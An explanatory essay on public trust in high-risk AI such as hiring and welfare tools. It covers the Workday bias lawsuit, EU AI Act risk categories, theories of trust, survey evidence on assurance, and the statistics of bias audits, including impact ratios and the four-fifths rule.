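# Public trust in high-risk AI: what proof of fairness and competence would take

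## High-risk uses, assurance, and the difference between trust and trustworthiness

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now sort job applications, pick out welfare claims for investigation, read medical scans and drive cars. Because of a mistake in one of these uses, someone can lose a job, an income, the chance of a timely diagnosis or their life. Companies, regulators and researchers therefore check such systems and report what they find. This practice is called assurance. It bears on whether a system deserves trust and whether people will trust it. These two questions are easily confused, but people may distrust a good system or trust a bad one.

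In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a company whose human resources software large employers use to screen applicants. He claims that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He also alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). In June 2026 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). One surviving claim is that the software can screen out people with disabilities through indirect signs, such as gaps in their employment history. The judge has not decided whether any discrimination took place. A hearing on whether the suit can become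 a class action is scheduled for March 2027 (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

Workday calls the claims false. It says its tools make no hiring decisions and assess only qualifications, and that it tests them rigorously to confirm they do not harm protected groups.

Before she could trust the software, a rejected applicant would need to know whether it ranks people who would do the job well higher than people who would not, and whether it turns away Black, older or disabled applicants more often than others with the same qualifications. She would also need to know who ran the tests, what they measured, whether anyone outside the company saw the results, and what the employer did with the software's output. Workday's statement touches on some of this but gives her nothing she could check. She would first have to know that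 software was involved, and Claims Journal reports experts' view that many applicants do not. That may be one reason there are few such lawsuits.

### Which uses count as high-risk

A use of AI is high-risk if an error or an unfair decision can seriously harm someone's health, safety, livelihood or rights. The term applies to the use rather than the software, so if the same language model drafts menus and ranks job applicants, only the ranking is high-risk.

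The European Union wrote this idea into law in its AI Act of 2024. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes to the high-risk label. The product route covers AI that is a product under existing EU safety law, or a safety component of one, if that law also requires an outside body to assess the product. Typical products are medical devices, lifts and machinery. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since July, narrowed this route. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The amendments also postponed the legal duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for products.

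The other route is a list. The European Union's *Annex III* names eight areas:

- biometrics, such as recognising people at a distance or reading their emotions
- critical infrastructure, including road traffic, water and electricity
- education, from admissions to the detection of cheating
- employment, including the filtering of applications, promotion and dismissal
- essential services, among them public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, and emergency calls
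- law enforcement, for example assessing whether someone will reoffend
- migration, asylum and border control
- courts and elections

The list of high-risk uses includes scoring a person's creditworthiness, but the same entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A provider may also conclude that its own system is not high-risk, even though it falls in a listed area. Under Article 6 of the Act, whose text the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the provider must then document its reasoning. This exemption does not apply to any system that profiles people, which in EU law includes predicting how someone will perform at work. A tool that scores applicants on their likely performance would therefore count as high-risk even if its provider disagreed.

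### What trust rests on

Research on trust in AI takes much of its vocabulary from management studies. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Trusting an AI system, or the people who run it, therefore means being willing to depend on them when they could harm you.

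Predictability and compliance can look like trust, but they fall outside this definition. A boss who always punishes people who bring him bad news is predictable, which is why nobody wants to bring him any. A screening tool that rejected every applicant with a career gap would be just as predictable. People also often comply because they have no alternative. An applicant who uploads her CV because the employer accepts applications no other way has shown no trust in the software, so the number of people who use an AI system is poor evidence of how many trust it.

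Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier theories of why one party trusts another and reduced the reasons to three. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a brilliant analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence is how much the trusted party wants to do good to the person trusting it, apart from any profit. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person trusting finds acceptable, and people judge it by the party's past conduct, what others report, and whether its actions match its words. Each is a matter of degree, and doubt about any one of them can undermine trust.

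The two main kinds of test for AI systems match these grounds only roughly. A competence test checks whether a system does a stated task well enough, under stated conditions, for the proposed use. It gives evidence of ability, but only for that task. A bias audit checks whether a system's results or errors differ between groups of people. This partly measures ability too. A scan-reading system that missed twice as many tumours in women as in men would be worse at reading women's scans, whatever anyone intended. But a bias audit also bears on integrity, because equal treatment is a principle that most people expect a company to keep, and because a company that promises fair tools has given its word. Neither test measures benevolence. Workday's customers are employers, for example, so an applicant cannot assume that the company has her interests in mind.

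In Mayer and colleagues' model, people also differ in their general propensity to trust, so the same assurance evidence will persuade one applicant and not another. Mayer and colleagues propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when the parties have had few dealings and may have to rely on reports from third parties. They did not test this hypothesis in the article, but it fits the applicant's position, since she gets one rejection and no relationship, and so has little to go on except other people's reports.

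### Well-placed trust

The three grounds in this model are perceptions, so it explains why people trust but not whether their trust is justified. For example, a company could raise its perceived integrity with a good advertising campaign.

In *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that trust is valuable to the person who gives it only if it is well placed, and that misplaced trust is valuable chiefly to people who deceive others. In a 2013 talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she concluded that "more trust is not an intelligent aim" and that people should want more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else.

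She argues that organisations should not treat low trust as the thing to fix, because they cannot produce trust directly; other people give it or withhold it. An organisation can instead be trustworthy, meaning that it deserves trust whether or not anyone gives it, and then supply evidence of its honesty, competence, reliability and motives in the matter at hand. Polls are little help because they record attitudes towards whole classes of people or institutions, and those attitudes can differ from what the evidence supports. Finding out who is trustworthy is much harder, partly because the untrustworthy have to hide that they are. On this view, an audit is useful when it helps people distinguish trustworthy organisations from untrustworthy ones, and an audit that reassures them about a bad company is worse than no audit.

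O'Neill also noticed that twenty or thirty years of tighter accountability in public life had coincided with falling trust, which challenges the hope that more checking will bring more trust. Part of her explanation is that much of the resulting information is useless to the people it should inform, like consent forms that patients sign but cannot follow. She cites the polls only in general terms, and the coincidence does not show that tighter accountability reduced trust. Still, her explanation is plausible, and a technical audit of a hiring algorithm could be just as useless to an applicant who cannot understand it.

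Trust and trustworthiness can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), uses nearly the same scheme. The examples here are O'Neill's.

| | Trustworthy | Not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted** | Warranted trust: a shopper who knows little about computers goes by the specification, the brand and the guarantee, and gets a sound machine | Misplaced trust: investors hand their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff |
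| **Not trusted** | Unwarranted distrust: parents refuse the MMR vaccine in the mistaken belief that it is riskier than measles | Warranted distrust: savers avoid a bank that makes too many mistakes and cannot answer sensible questions |

The two errors have different costs. Misplaced trust exposes people to harm, while unwarranted distrust deprives them of something that would have helped.

Trust is seldom all or nothing, and engineers who study automation treat it as a matter of degree. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, call trust well calibrated when it matches what a system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust falls short of the capability, as when operators in some paper mills rejected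 automated controllers and lost the benefits. Warranted trust, then, matches how trustworthy the system is.

Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Trust has poor resolution when a large difference in capability changes how much people trust a system only slightly. It has high specificity when it depends on the particular function and time. For example, a recruiter might rightly trust a tool to pull dates out of a CV but distrust its ranking of candidates, or trust last year's version but not this year's.

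Most of this research concerns operators, such as pilots and ships' officers, who watch a machine at work and can usually take over from it. They have a chance to calibrate their trust by experience. A rejected applicant sees one output, cannot override it, and never learns how the people the tool preferred turned out. Her trust can match the system's quality only if someone else measures that quality and tells her.

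### The objection that nobody can trust software

Some philosophers would reject the idea of trusting a system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers mostly model trust on trust between persons, though some extend it to groups, institutions and governments. On many accounts, a trustworthy person must have the right sort of motive for being reliable, such as goodwill or the knowledge that someone is counting on her. The objection is that software has no such motives, so it can fail but cannot betray anyone. On this view, people can rely on software but can trust only the people and institutions behind it. The definition from Mayer and colleagues fits this view, since it covers only a party that the person trusting perceives as acting "with volition".

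Lee and See take the opposite view. They define trust as an attitude towards an "agent", which may be a person or a piece of automation, and cite studies in which people respond to computers much as they do to other people. Scharowski (2024), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, adopts their definition for AI, partly because it does not require the trusted party to be human. He also distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. These are good reasons for psychologists to keep measuring trust in machines, but they do not answer the objection, because a machine does not acquire motives when people treat it as if it had them.

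If the objection is right, testing the software alone can show only that it is reliable. Judging integrity and benevolence means asking whether the company that built it and the organisation that uses it publish bad results along with good ones, profit from the errors, and correct wrong decisions when someone complains. Two employers could run identical screening software, but if one reads the rejected applications and the other deletes them, an applicant has reason to trust only the first.

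In practice the two camps are closer than their definitions suggest. When Lee and See adapt the three grounds of trust to machines, ability becomes performance (what the automation does), integrity becomes process (how it works) and benevolence becomes purpose (why someone built it). Because purpose concerns the designers, both views require evidence about organisations as well as software. They still disagree about whether a good test result justifies trusting the software or only relying on it.

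### The vocabulary of assurance

Assurance means measuring and evaluating a system's trustworthiness and communicating the result to those who need it. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) gives a similar definition and traces the term to accountancy. According to the CDEI, assurance has to solve an information problem (finding out whether a system is trustworthy) and a communication problem (getting that evidence to people in a form they can use).

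The CDEI also borrows a list of the elements of a proper assurance exercise from accountancy. The exercise involves the party responsible for the system, the practitioner who examines it, and the user who will depend on the conclusion. It needs a definite subject, such as one version of a hiring tool, criteria to judge that subject by, enough relevant evidence, and a stated conclusion. Workday's public reply to the lawsuit contains a conclusion but not the criteria or evidence.

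An audit checks a system or an organisation against criteria. Examples include bias audits and compliance audits, which examine whether an organisation follows its own policies, outside regulations and the law. In certification, an independent body formally states that a product, service, organisation or person has met a standard. In conformity assessment, a supplier shows that a product meets legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it, and this can include testing, inspection and certification. All of these rely on standards, and the UK government says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". A standard is an agreed and published way of doing or measuring something.

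The provider develops and supplies a system, and the deployer uses it on people. In Mobley's case, Workday is the provider and the employers are the deployers. In first-party checking, the provider examines its own system, as Workday does with in-house testing. This can be very good because the provider knows the system best, but the provider also has the most to lose from a bad result, and outsiders cannot tell careful testing from careless testing. In second-party checking, the deployer examines what it is buying. An employer has a strong reason to find out whether a tool picks good workers, but less reason to look for unfairness that could get it sued. In third-party checking, the auditor belongs to neither the provider nor the deployer.

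The employer usually uses these checks to decide whether to buy the software. The applicant bears the harm of a wrong rejection, yet she may not be any of the accountants' three parties. If she reads an independent audit and accepts it, she is trusting the auditor instead of Workday, and she needs grounds for that too. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, O'Neill observed that people need trust because every guarantee is incomplete, and that the question of who will guard the guardians has no complete answer.

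## What people say would make them trust AI in high-risk uses

An independent audit helps the rejected applicant only if she believes it. In polls over several years, people have fairly consistently reported low trust in AI, especially in rich countries, and large majorities have said they want someone to check the systems. It is much less clear whether these checks would make people trust AI more, because respondents have mostly had to predict their own reactions.

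### Where trust stands

In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey run with Bentley University, 27% of Americans said they trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. More people said AI does society more harm than good (39%) than said the reverse (9%), and 52% said it does equal amounts of each. Adults under 30 were less trusting, with 41% saying they did not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly.

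Neither question mentions a specific use of AI, so respondents could have been thinking of chatbots or unemployment when they answered. In the same survey, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, a worry that even a perfectly fair hiring tool would not address.

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and January 2025. They asked each person about one of four subjects, assigned at random: AI that informs medical decisions, AI that informs hiring and promotion, generative AI, or AI in general. Across all four, 54% were wary of trusting AI. In advanced economies 39% trusted it, compared with 57% in emerging ones. People had more faith in its technical ability than in its safety, security or ethical use.

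People also have more confidence in the usefulness of government AI than in its fairness. In the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), people rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes. Counting scores of 6 or above as confident, 43% were confident that services would be better tailored to individual needs, but only 35% that treatment would be fair and unbiased and 32% that personal information would be protected. The largest group, 35%, was confident of none of the six. YouGov (2026) polled 1,099 US citizens in the spring and found that 47% trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information, while 32% trusted it that much to make unbiased decisions. In the terms of Mayer and colleagues, many people grant AI some ability but doubt its integrity, or that of whoever runs it, so a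 good competence test would address only part of their doubt.

Averaging people's views of AI as a whole also hides large differences between uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?*, run with the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 3,513 UK residents from a randomly recruited panel in October and November 2024. Respondents rated benefit and concern separately, so they could report high levels of both.

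| Use | Had heard of it | Thought it beneficial | Were concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 90% | 91% | 39% |
| Robotic care assistants | 24% | 55% | 58% |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 18% | 47% | 59% |
| Driverless cars | 93% | 45% | 75% |
| Mental health chatbots | 25% | 36% | 63% |

Using AI to estimate cancer risk from a scan was also popular, with 86% calling it beneficial. Fewer than one in five people had heard of AI in welfare decisions, so most of the concern about it must be a first reaction to a short description. People aren't always more comfortable with uses they know, since driverless cars were both the best known of these uses and the most worrying. A use can also be popular overall and still alarm the people who expect it to go wrong for them. Among Black respondents, 57% were concerned about police facial recognition and 71%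 about welfare assessments, though these figures are rough because the sample included only 198 Black people.

### Support for independent checks

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall), a Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, found that 72% of US adults wanted independent experts to test and evaluate AI systems for safety before release, compared with 48% who wanted the government to do it and 37% who wanted the companies to do it themselves. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June poll of 1,690 US adults, found that 89% favoured independent review of "the most powerful systems" before deployment. The same share favoured making companies publish their safety results.

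These questions concern AI in general or the most powerful models. But the software that ranks applicants for a warehouse job may be a simple program, and the word "safety" is unlikely to make people think of an unfair rejection. *Support for Policies to Prevent AI Discrimination and Bias* (Voss, 2026) reports on a poll that does name such uses. It found that 66% of Americans favoured testing AI for racial and gender bias before its use in hiring, housing and lending. More of them, 75%, favoured making companies prove that their systems do not discriminate, although it is hard to see how a company could prove this without testing. The poll's sponsor, the Leadership Conference, is a civil rights group that campaigns for such rules, and the 1,000 respondents came from an opt-in panel, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Support for bias testing was not just a sign of distrust, since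 74% of people who expected AI to help them favoured it, compared with 68% of those who expected harm and 50% of those who expected neither.

People can support a law that requires AI testing and still distrust the systems that pass. Gillespie and colleagues asked about trust more directly, namely whether people "would be more willing to trust an AI system" under each of eight conditions. On average, 83% agreed. Agreement was highest for the right to keep one's data out of the system (86%) and lowest for assurance by an independent third party (74%). Monitoring for accuracy, human power to override the output, staff training and governing laws each scored 84%. In the 17 countries that the team had also surveyed in 2022, overall agreement had risen from 72% to 80%.

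I would not lean hard on the 83%.

That figure includes people who agreed only "somewhat", and seven of the eight conditions scored within four points of each other, although staff training and a right to opt out are very different protections. Many respondents may simply have approved of anything that sounded careful, and agreeing committed them to nothing. To learn whether assurance changes trust, researchers have to show it to some people and not to others, as experiments with certification labels do. What people say about trust can also be a poor guide to what they do. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51% of Americans had used AI to research topics that interested them, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time.

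Gillespie and colleagues also built a statistical model of what predicts trust. The strongest predictor, with a weight of 0.62, combined the belief that current laws make AI safe with confidence that companies, governments and other institutions will use it in the public's interest. Expected benefits had a weight of 0.23, knowledge of AI 0.11 and perceived risks −0.08. If these factors cause trust, better safeguards and more credible institutions would do most to raise it. But people reported these factors and their trust at the same time, and those who already trust AI may assume for that reason that the laws are adequate. Confidence that institutions will use AI well is also very close to trust in AI itself, which would inflate the 0.62 weight.

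Even if the model is right, the institutions may lack the credibility to help. According to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54%.

### What 35 people made of assurance

Independent assurance came last in one survey, which is odd because Americans preferred independent experts in another. A small British study, *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), offers a possible explanation. The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit commissioned it from the research company Thinks Insight & Strategy to learn how to talk to the public about assurance. Thirty-five people each joined two 90-minute online focus groups, a week apart. The first session covered AI, trust in other products and first impressions of assurance. In the second,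 participants discussed assurance terms as applied to driverless cars, personalised healthcare, AI-designed lesson plans and facial recognition for unlocking phones.

Nobody had heard of "AI assurance", but people grasped the idea quickly by thinking of car safety tests, school inspections and financial regulation. They did not normally look for evidence of such checks, and went by the brand, what their friends used, whether a website looked well made, and marks such as the browser's padlock. These shortcuts save effort, but some are weak evidence, since a dishonest company can also pay for a good website.

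Thinks rated how far each term reassured people:

| Reassurance | Terms |
|---|---|
| High | safety testing, validation, risk assessment, legally compliant |
| Medium | performance testing, impact assessment, audit |
| Low | bias, bias audit, discrimination, formal verification, compliance audit, conformity assessment, trusted third party |

Participants responded well to the term "safety testing" because they could picture it; one man thought of seat belts and airbags. They also responded well to "validation", partly because its accompanying explanation mentioned an independent check, so they may have liked the explanation more than the word. They suspected that companies do "performance testing" for the companies' own benefit. When they saw "conformity assessment", the term in EU law, they asked what the system had to conform to.

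Many participants thought "bias audit" was jargon. But the plainer words "bias" and "discrimination" reassured people no better, so the wording wasn't the only problem. Most participants struggled to see how technology could treat job applicants unfairly. The exceptions were some people from ethnic minorities and some who knew more about how AI works. Even those who recognised the risk doubted that anyone could check for it, because the checkers would have their own prejudices and people disagree about what is fair. One man asked, "How do you put that in AI and how do you measure that?"

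The choice of example probably made people respond worse to the fairness terms. Thinks tested the safety terms on driverless cars but the fairness terms on lesson plans, where the harm from bias is harder to picture. One woman objected that a child's race and gender have no bearing on learning. A group discussing a tool that turned away qualified Black applicants might have reacted differently to the same words.

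Participants cared at least as much about who checked the AI as about how it was checked. They wanted an independent body with technical expertise, and assumed that developers, who profit from a release, would pass their own products. For healthcare they preferred familiar organisations such as the National Health Service or the British Medical Association. Some saw a clear role for government in certifying AI, while others doubted its competence. The term "trusted third party" was poorly received because people could not tell whether it meant an independent body or another business. That may be why the unnamed "independent third party" in Gillespie and colleagues' survey scored lower than the other assurances, while "independent experts" ranked above both government and companies in Gallup's.

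How much assurance people wanted depended on the use. They already trusted their phones to recognise their faces and did not ask who had tested the software. Participants understood safety testing for driverless cars well, but many still would not have got in one. Some said they would consider it only once the cars were in wide use and had proved safe. That is a reasonable demand for evidence, but it suits cars better than hiring tools, because wrongful rejections are mostly not visible the way crashes are. Years of wide use might therefore reveal very little about a hiring tool.

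A study of 35 people can show how and why a phrase fails, which a tick-box survey rarely can, but it can't show how common each reaction is. Thinks gives its ratings without counts. Only 12 participants belonged to ethnic minorities, so the remark that some of them were more alert to bias would need testing in a larger study.

### Whether a guarantee of fairness would raise trust

The focus groups seem to conflict with the Federation of American Scientists' *Americans Would Trust AI More If Fairness Was Guaranteed* (2026), whose title reads like a poll result. The post introduces ten policy proposals, and the Pew and Edelman surveys it links to are about how little people trust AI and the institutions in charge of it now. The longer essay that accompanies it, *SOURCE CODE*, cites Pew's finding that half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and argues that the public will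 not trust AI that seems to distribute opportunities and burdens unfairly. The essay cites no survey that asked Americans whether guaranteed fairness would change their minds.

If people value fairness and doubt that AI has it, convincing them that a system is fair ought to raise their trust. There is better evidence for those two premises than for the conclusion. Vigers and Lall found that only 2% of Americans fully trust AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, and 29% trust it somewhat. In Verasight's *Above all, Americans want government AI to be unbiased*, a September 2023 poll of 2,000 adults, 31% said that lack of bias mattered most when government uses AI to make decisions, and 27% said accuracy did.

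Convincing people that AI is fair is difficult, because they may want fairness and still not trust the test for it. A bias audit of one system on one set of data falls well short of a guarantee, and the British participants doubted that anyone could measure fairness at all. Gillespie and colleagues' large survey cannot settle the matter, because none of its eight conditions mentioned equal treatment. According to the Federation's own essay, a test would not be enough anyway, because trust also depends on a legitimate purpose, human oversight and remedies when things go wrong.

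Trust may also depend on what people compare the system with. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 44% said a benefit of using AI to assess loans was that it would discriminate less than banking professionals, and 39% said the same of AI compared with welfare officers. A person can doubt that software is unbiased and still expect it to be fairer than a loan officer. An audit that reports only the software's results would not let that person compare the two.

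### Accuracy, explanation and a human in the decision

People also want explanations for decisions, which neither a bias audit nor a competence test supplies. The Ada Lovelace Institute told survey respondents that AI often aims to decide faster and more accurately than a human can, but that explaining its decisions may not always be possible. In response, 62% said an explanation should always accompany a decision, and only 8% thought accuracy mattered more. Respondents aged 18 to 34 most often said an explanation should sometimes be given even if it reduces accuracy, while those aged 55 and over most often said humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them.

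In Verasight's 2023 poll, by contrast, only 12% of American respondents put an understandable system first, fewer than half as many as chose an accurate one. The two polls differ in country and year, and Verasight asked only about government. The wording probably matters too. One of the British options combined an explanation with a human decision-maker, so people who mainly wanted a human would have added to the support for explanation. Respondents also faced no consequences for their choice. Support for accuracy might grow if the question said how many more cancers the unexplained system would find.

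In March 2026, Quinnipiac University pollsters asked 1,397 US adults whom they would rely on if an AI tool were proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. Most (81%) chose a combination of both, while 14% chose a human alone and 3% the AI alone. Even if the AI were proven more accurate, then, most people would still want a human involved. One of the university's computer scientists took this as a sign of distrust, but it need not be, because two readers may catch more than one and the question did not say how accurate the combination would be.

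The British respondents expressed the same wish for protection when asked what would make them more comfortable with AI. Laws and regulation came first at 72%, followed by a way to appeal against an AI's decision at 65% and information about how the system had decided at 61%. An appeal limits the damage of a wrong decision, so even people who think the software is bad can accept its use without trusting it much.

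### Refusing a use however well tested

Some people reject AI in high-risk decisions regardless of the evidence. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* covers an online survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026. Between 45% and 54% said AI should have no part in decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision unsupervised. About a third would allow it to assist with hiring, and about a quarter with parole.

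An essay from the Federation of American Scientists gives reasons for rejecting AI that would still apply if it performed better. Software that monitors workers and sets their schedules can reduce their autonomy even when it is accurate. For such uses, the essay argues, the public should first ask whether the use is legitimate, who benefits and who bears the risks. Some Thinks participants reasoned similarly. They disliked AI in classrooms and as a healthcare assistant because it might replace people, so assurance did little to ease their concerns. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 82% worried that robotic care assistants would deprive people of human contact, a problem that safer robots would not solve.

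An applicant may accept that a hiring tool is accurate and fair but still refuse it because she believes a person should decide whether she gets the job. Her refusal doesn't rest on a factual mistake that better evidence could correct, unlike the unwarranted distrust of O'Neill's vaccine-refusing parents.

It is unclear how many of the Rutgers respondents refused on principle. Some may have assumed that AI decides badly, and might change their minds if shown otherwise. Gallup found that the share of Americans who think AI performs worse than people fell by seven points for driving and five for medical advice between 2023 and 2026, though it hardly changed for hiring recommendations. When Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that AI had been proven accurate, only 14% wanted it kept out of reading scans. But reading a scan differs from choosing whom to hire or release. A biopsy can later show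 whether the scan was read correctly, while a parole decision also involves a judgement about what someone deserves. To separate principled refusals from doubts about how well AI decides, a pollster could tell people who reject AI in hiring that a tool had proved fairer and more accurate than human recruiters, and ask them again.

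## How a bias audit measures unfairness

One man in the British focus groups asked how anyone could measure bias in AI. Auditors mostly do it by counting how often a system selects, rejects or wrongly flags people in different groups and comparing the results. They then work out how much of any difference could be chance, look for its cause, and judge whether it is acceptable. The arithmetic is easy, but the result depends heavily on what the auditor decides to count.

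### Choosing the decision, the groups and the data

Suppose an employer uses software to score job applicants and interviews those who score highest. An auditor could examine the scores, the invitations to interview or the eventual job offers. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) draw on their work at the audit company Eticas.ai to warn against auditing only the software. They have seen the final result change significantly because of technical choices made before the software runs and human decisions made afterwards.

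The auditor then chooses which groups to compare, usually by sex and race, and needs to know which group each person belongs to. An employer that never asked applicants about disability cannot compare disabled applicants with the rest.

The auditor also needs to define the outcome carefully, because being selected can be a benefit, such as a job interview, or a burden, such as a welfare investigation. Even for a single decision, the size of the disparity depends on whether the auditor counts successes or failures. If software passes 99% of men and 95% of women, the women's pass rate is 96% of the men's, but the software rejects women five times as often as men.

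The most relevant data are records of the system's actual use. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, does not specify what period or place the data must come from. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspect that some published audits used applicants from outside the city. Auditors also tend to depend on whatever data the audited company gives them. To deter false reporting, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators rerun a small share of audited systems in full.

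### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The selection rate is the share of a group that the system selects. The impact ratio compares it with the rate of the group selected most often:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

If an employer interviews 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.8 (40% divided by 50%).

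That figure is exactly at the threshold of the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that the procedure disadvantages the group. With one fewer woman interviewed, the ratio would be 0.78, below the threshold. The threshold is only a rule of thumb, so a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small.

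Many tools produce a score rather than a yes or no, so the selection rate depends on the cut-off. The rules proposed for Local Law 144 had auditors compare the share of each group scoring above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues showed in *Local Law 144* (2023) how this can hide a gap. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with an average of 50, but one group's scores are more spread out (a standard deviation of 12, against 8). Half of each group scores above the median of 50, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only people who score above 60, it selects about 20% of the first group and 11% of the second, and the ratio falls to about 0.52.

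Filippi and colleagues found the same problem in data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company, which had built ten scoring models and used 50 out of 100 as its cut-off. They checked each model for gender and for ethnicity, making 20 comparisons. In three of them, at least one group fell below 0.8 at the company's cut-off, but no group did under the median test. An auditor should therefore test the cut-off the employer uses, and test again if the employer changes it.

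### How much of the gap could be chance

A different hundred men and hundred women would have given a somewhat different ratio. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. For an impact ratio they usually work with its logarithm, whose standard error is

√[(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)]

where p is each group's selection rate and n its size. Here that comes to √(0.010 + 0.015), or about 0.16, and the interval runs from about 0.59 to 1.09. The data are compatible with software that strongly disfavours women and with software that slightly favours them. With 10,000 people in each group and the same selection rates, the interval shrinks to about 0.78 to 0.83. Chance is then a very poor explanation for the gap, though the auditor still could not say on which side of 0.8 the true ratio lies.

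Large samples can also reveal gaps that pass the four-fifths rule. If the employer interviewed 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,800 of 10,000 women, the ratio would be 0.96, well above the 0.8 threshold. But the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance, and 200 fewer women than men would have been interviewed.

For small groups, the intervals become so wide that the ratio is nearly useless. If four of ten Native American women get interviews, compared with 50 of 100 applicants in the most selected group, the ratio is again 0.8, but the interval runs from roughly 0.37 to 1.75. Local Law 144 lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino object that this excludes some of the people the law should protect. Native American women are about 0.1% of New York's population, and women of two or more races are 1.8%. They want the 2% rule abolished,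 but they also want audits to use only the past 12 months of data, which would make the small groups even smaller. Pooling data from several years or employers would help, but it would also mix different versions of the tool.

Overlapping groups add to the problem. Suppose the employer interviews 60 of 100 Black men, 40 of 100 Black women, 40 of 100 white men and 60 of 100 white women. Half of the applicants of each sex and each race get interviews, so separate checks by sex and by race show no disparity. Yet Black women and white men each have an impact ratio of 0.67. An auditor would find this only by checking each combination of sex and race, and those groups are smaller.

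Comparing more groups also increases the gap expected by chance. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) calculated that when there is no real disparity, the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups is on average about 2.25 times the gap between two groups. In an earlier draft, they had compared a six-group gap with the difference between two runs and mistakenly reported the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as substantial disparity.

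### Counting mistakes

Selection rates leave out whether the system picked the right people. To find that out, an auditor needs to know who really had the condition or conduct the system looks for, and then calculates three rates for each group:

- true positive rate: of the people who have it, the share whom the system flags
- false positive rate: of the people who do not have it, the share whom the system flags anyway
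- share of correct flags: of the people whom the system flags, the share who really have it

All three measures generally cannot be equal across groups at once. In an invented example, a system flags benefit claims for investigation in two groups of 1,000 claimants with different base rates. Half the claims in Group A actually break the rules, compared with a fifth in Group B. In both groups, the system catches 60% of the true cases, and 80% of its flags are correct.

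| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 200 |
| True cases flagged | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Honest claimants flagged | 75 | 30 |
| Share of correct flags | 300 of 375 (80%) | 120 of 150 (80%) |
| False positive rate | 75 of 500 (15%) | 30 of 800 (3.75%) |

An honest claimant in Group A is four times as likely to face investigation as one in Group B. No programmer put that in. If four flags in five are correct, every four true cases flagged bring one honest person with them, and Group A has more true cases and fewer honest people to share the false flags. In symbols, with b for the base rate and s for the share of correct flags,

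false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − s)/s × true positive rate

If two groups have different base rates but the same positive predictive value and true positive rate, their false positive rates must also differ. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017.

The auditor could insist on equal false positive rates instead. Suppose the agency changes the system so that it flags 15% of honest claimants in Group B too, while still catching 60% of those who broke the rules. It then flags 120 honest people and 120 rule-breakers in that group, so only half of its flags in Group B are correct, compared with 80% in Group A. Requiring equal selection rates causes a similar problem. If the system flagged 300 people in each group, at least 100 of those in Group B would be honest, because only 200 people in that group broke the rules.

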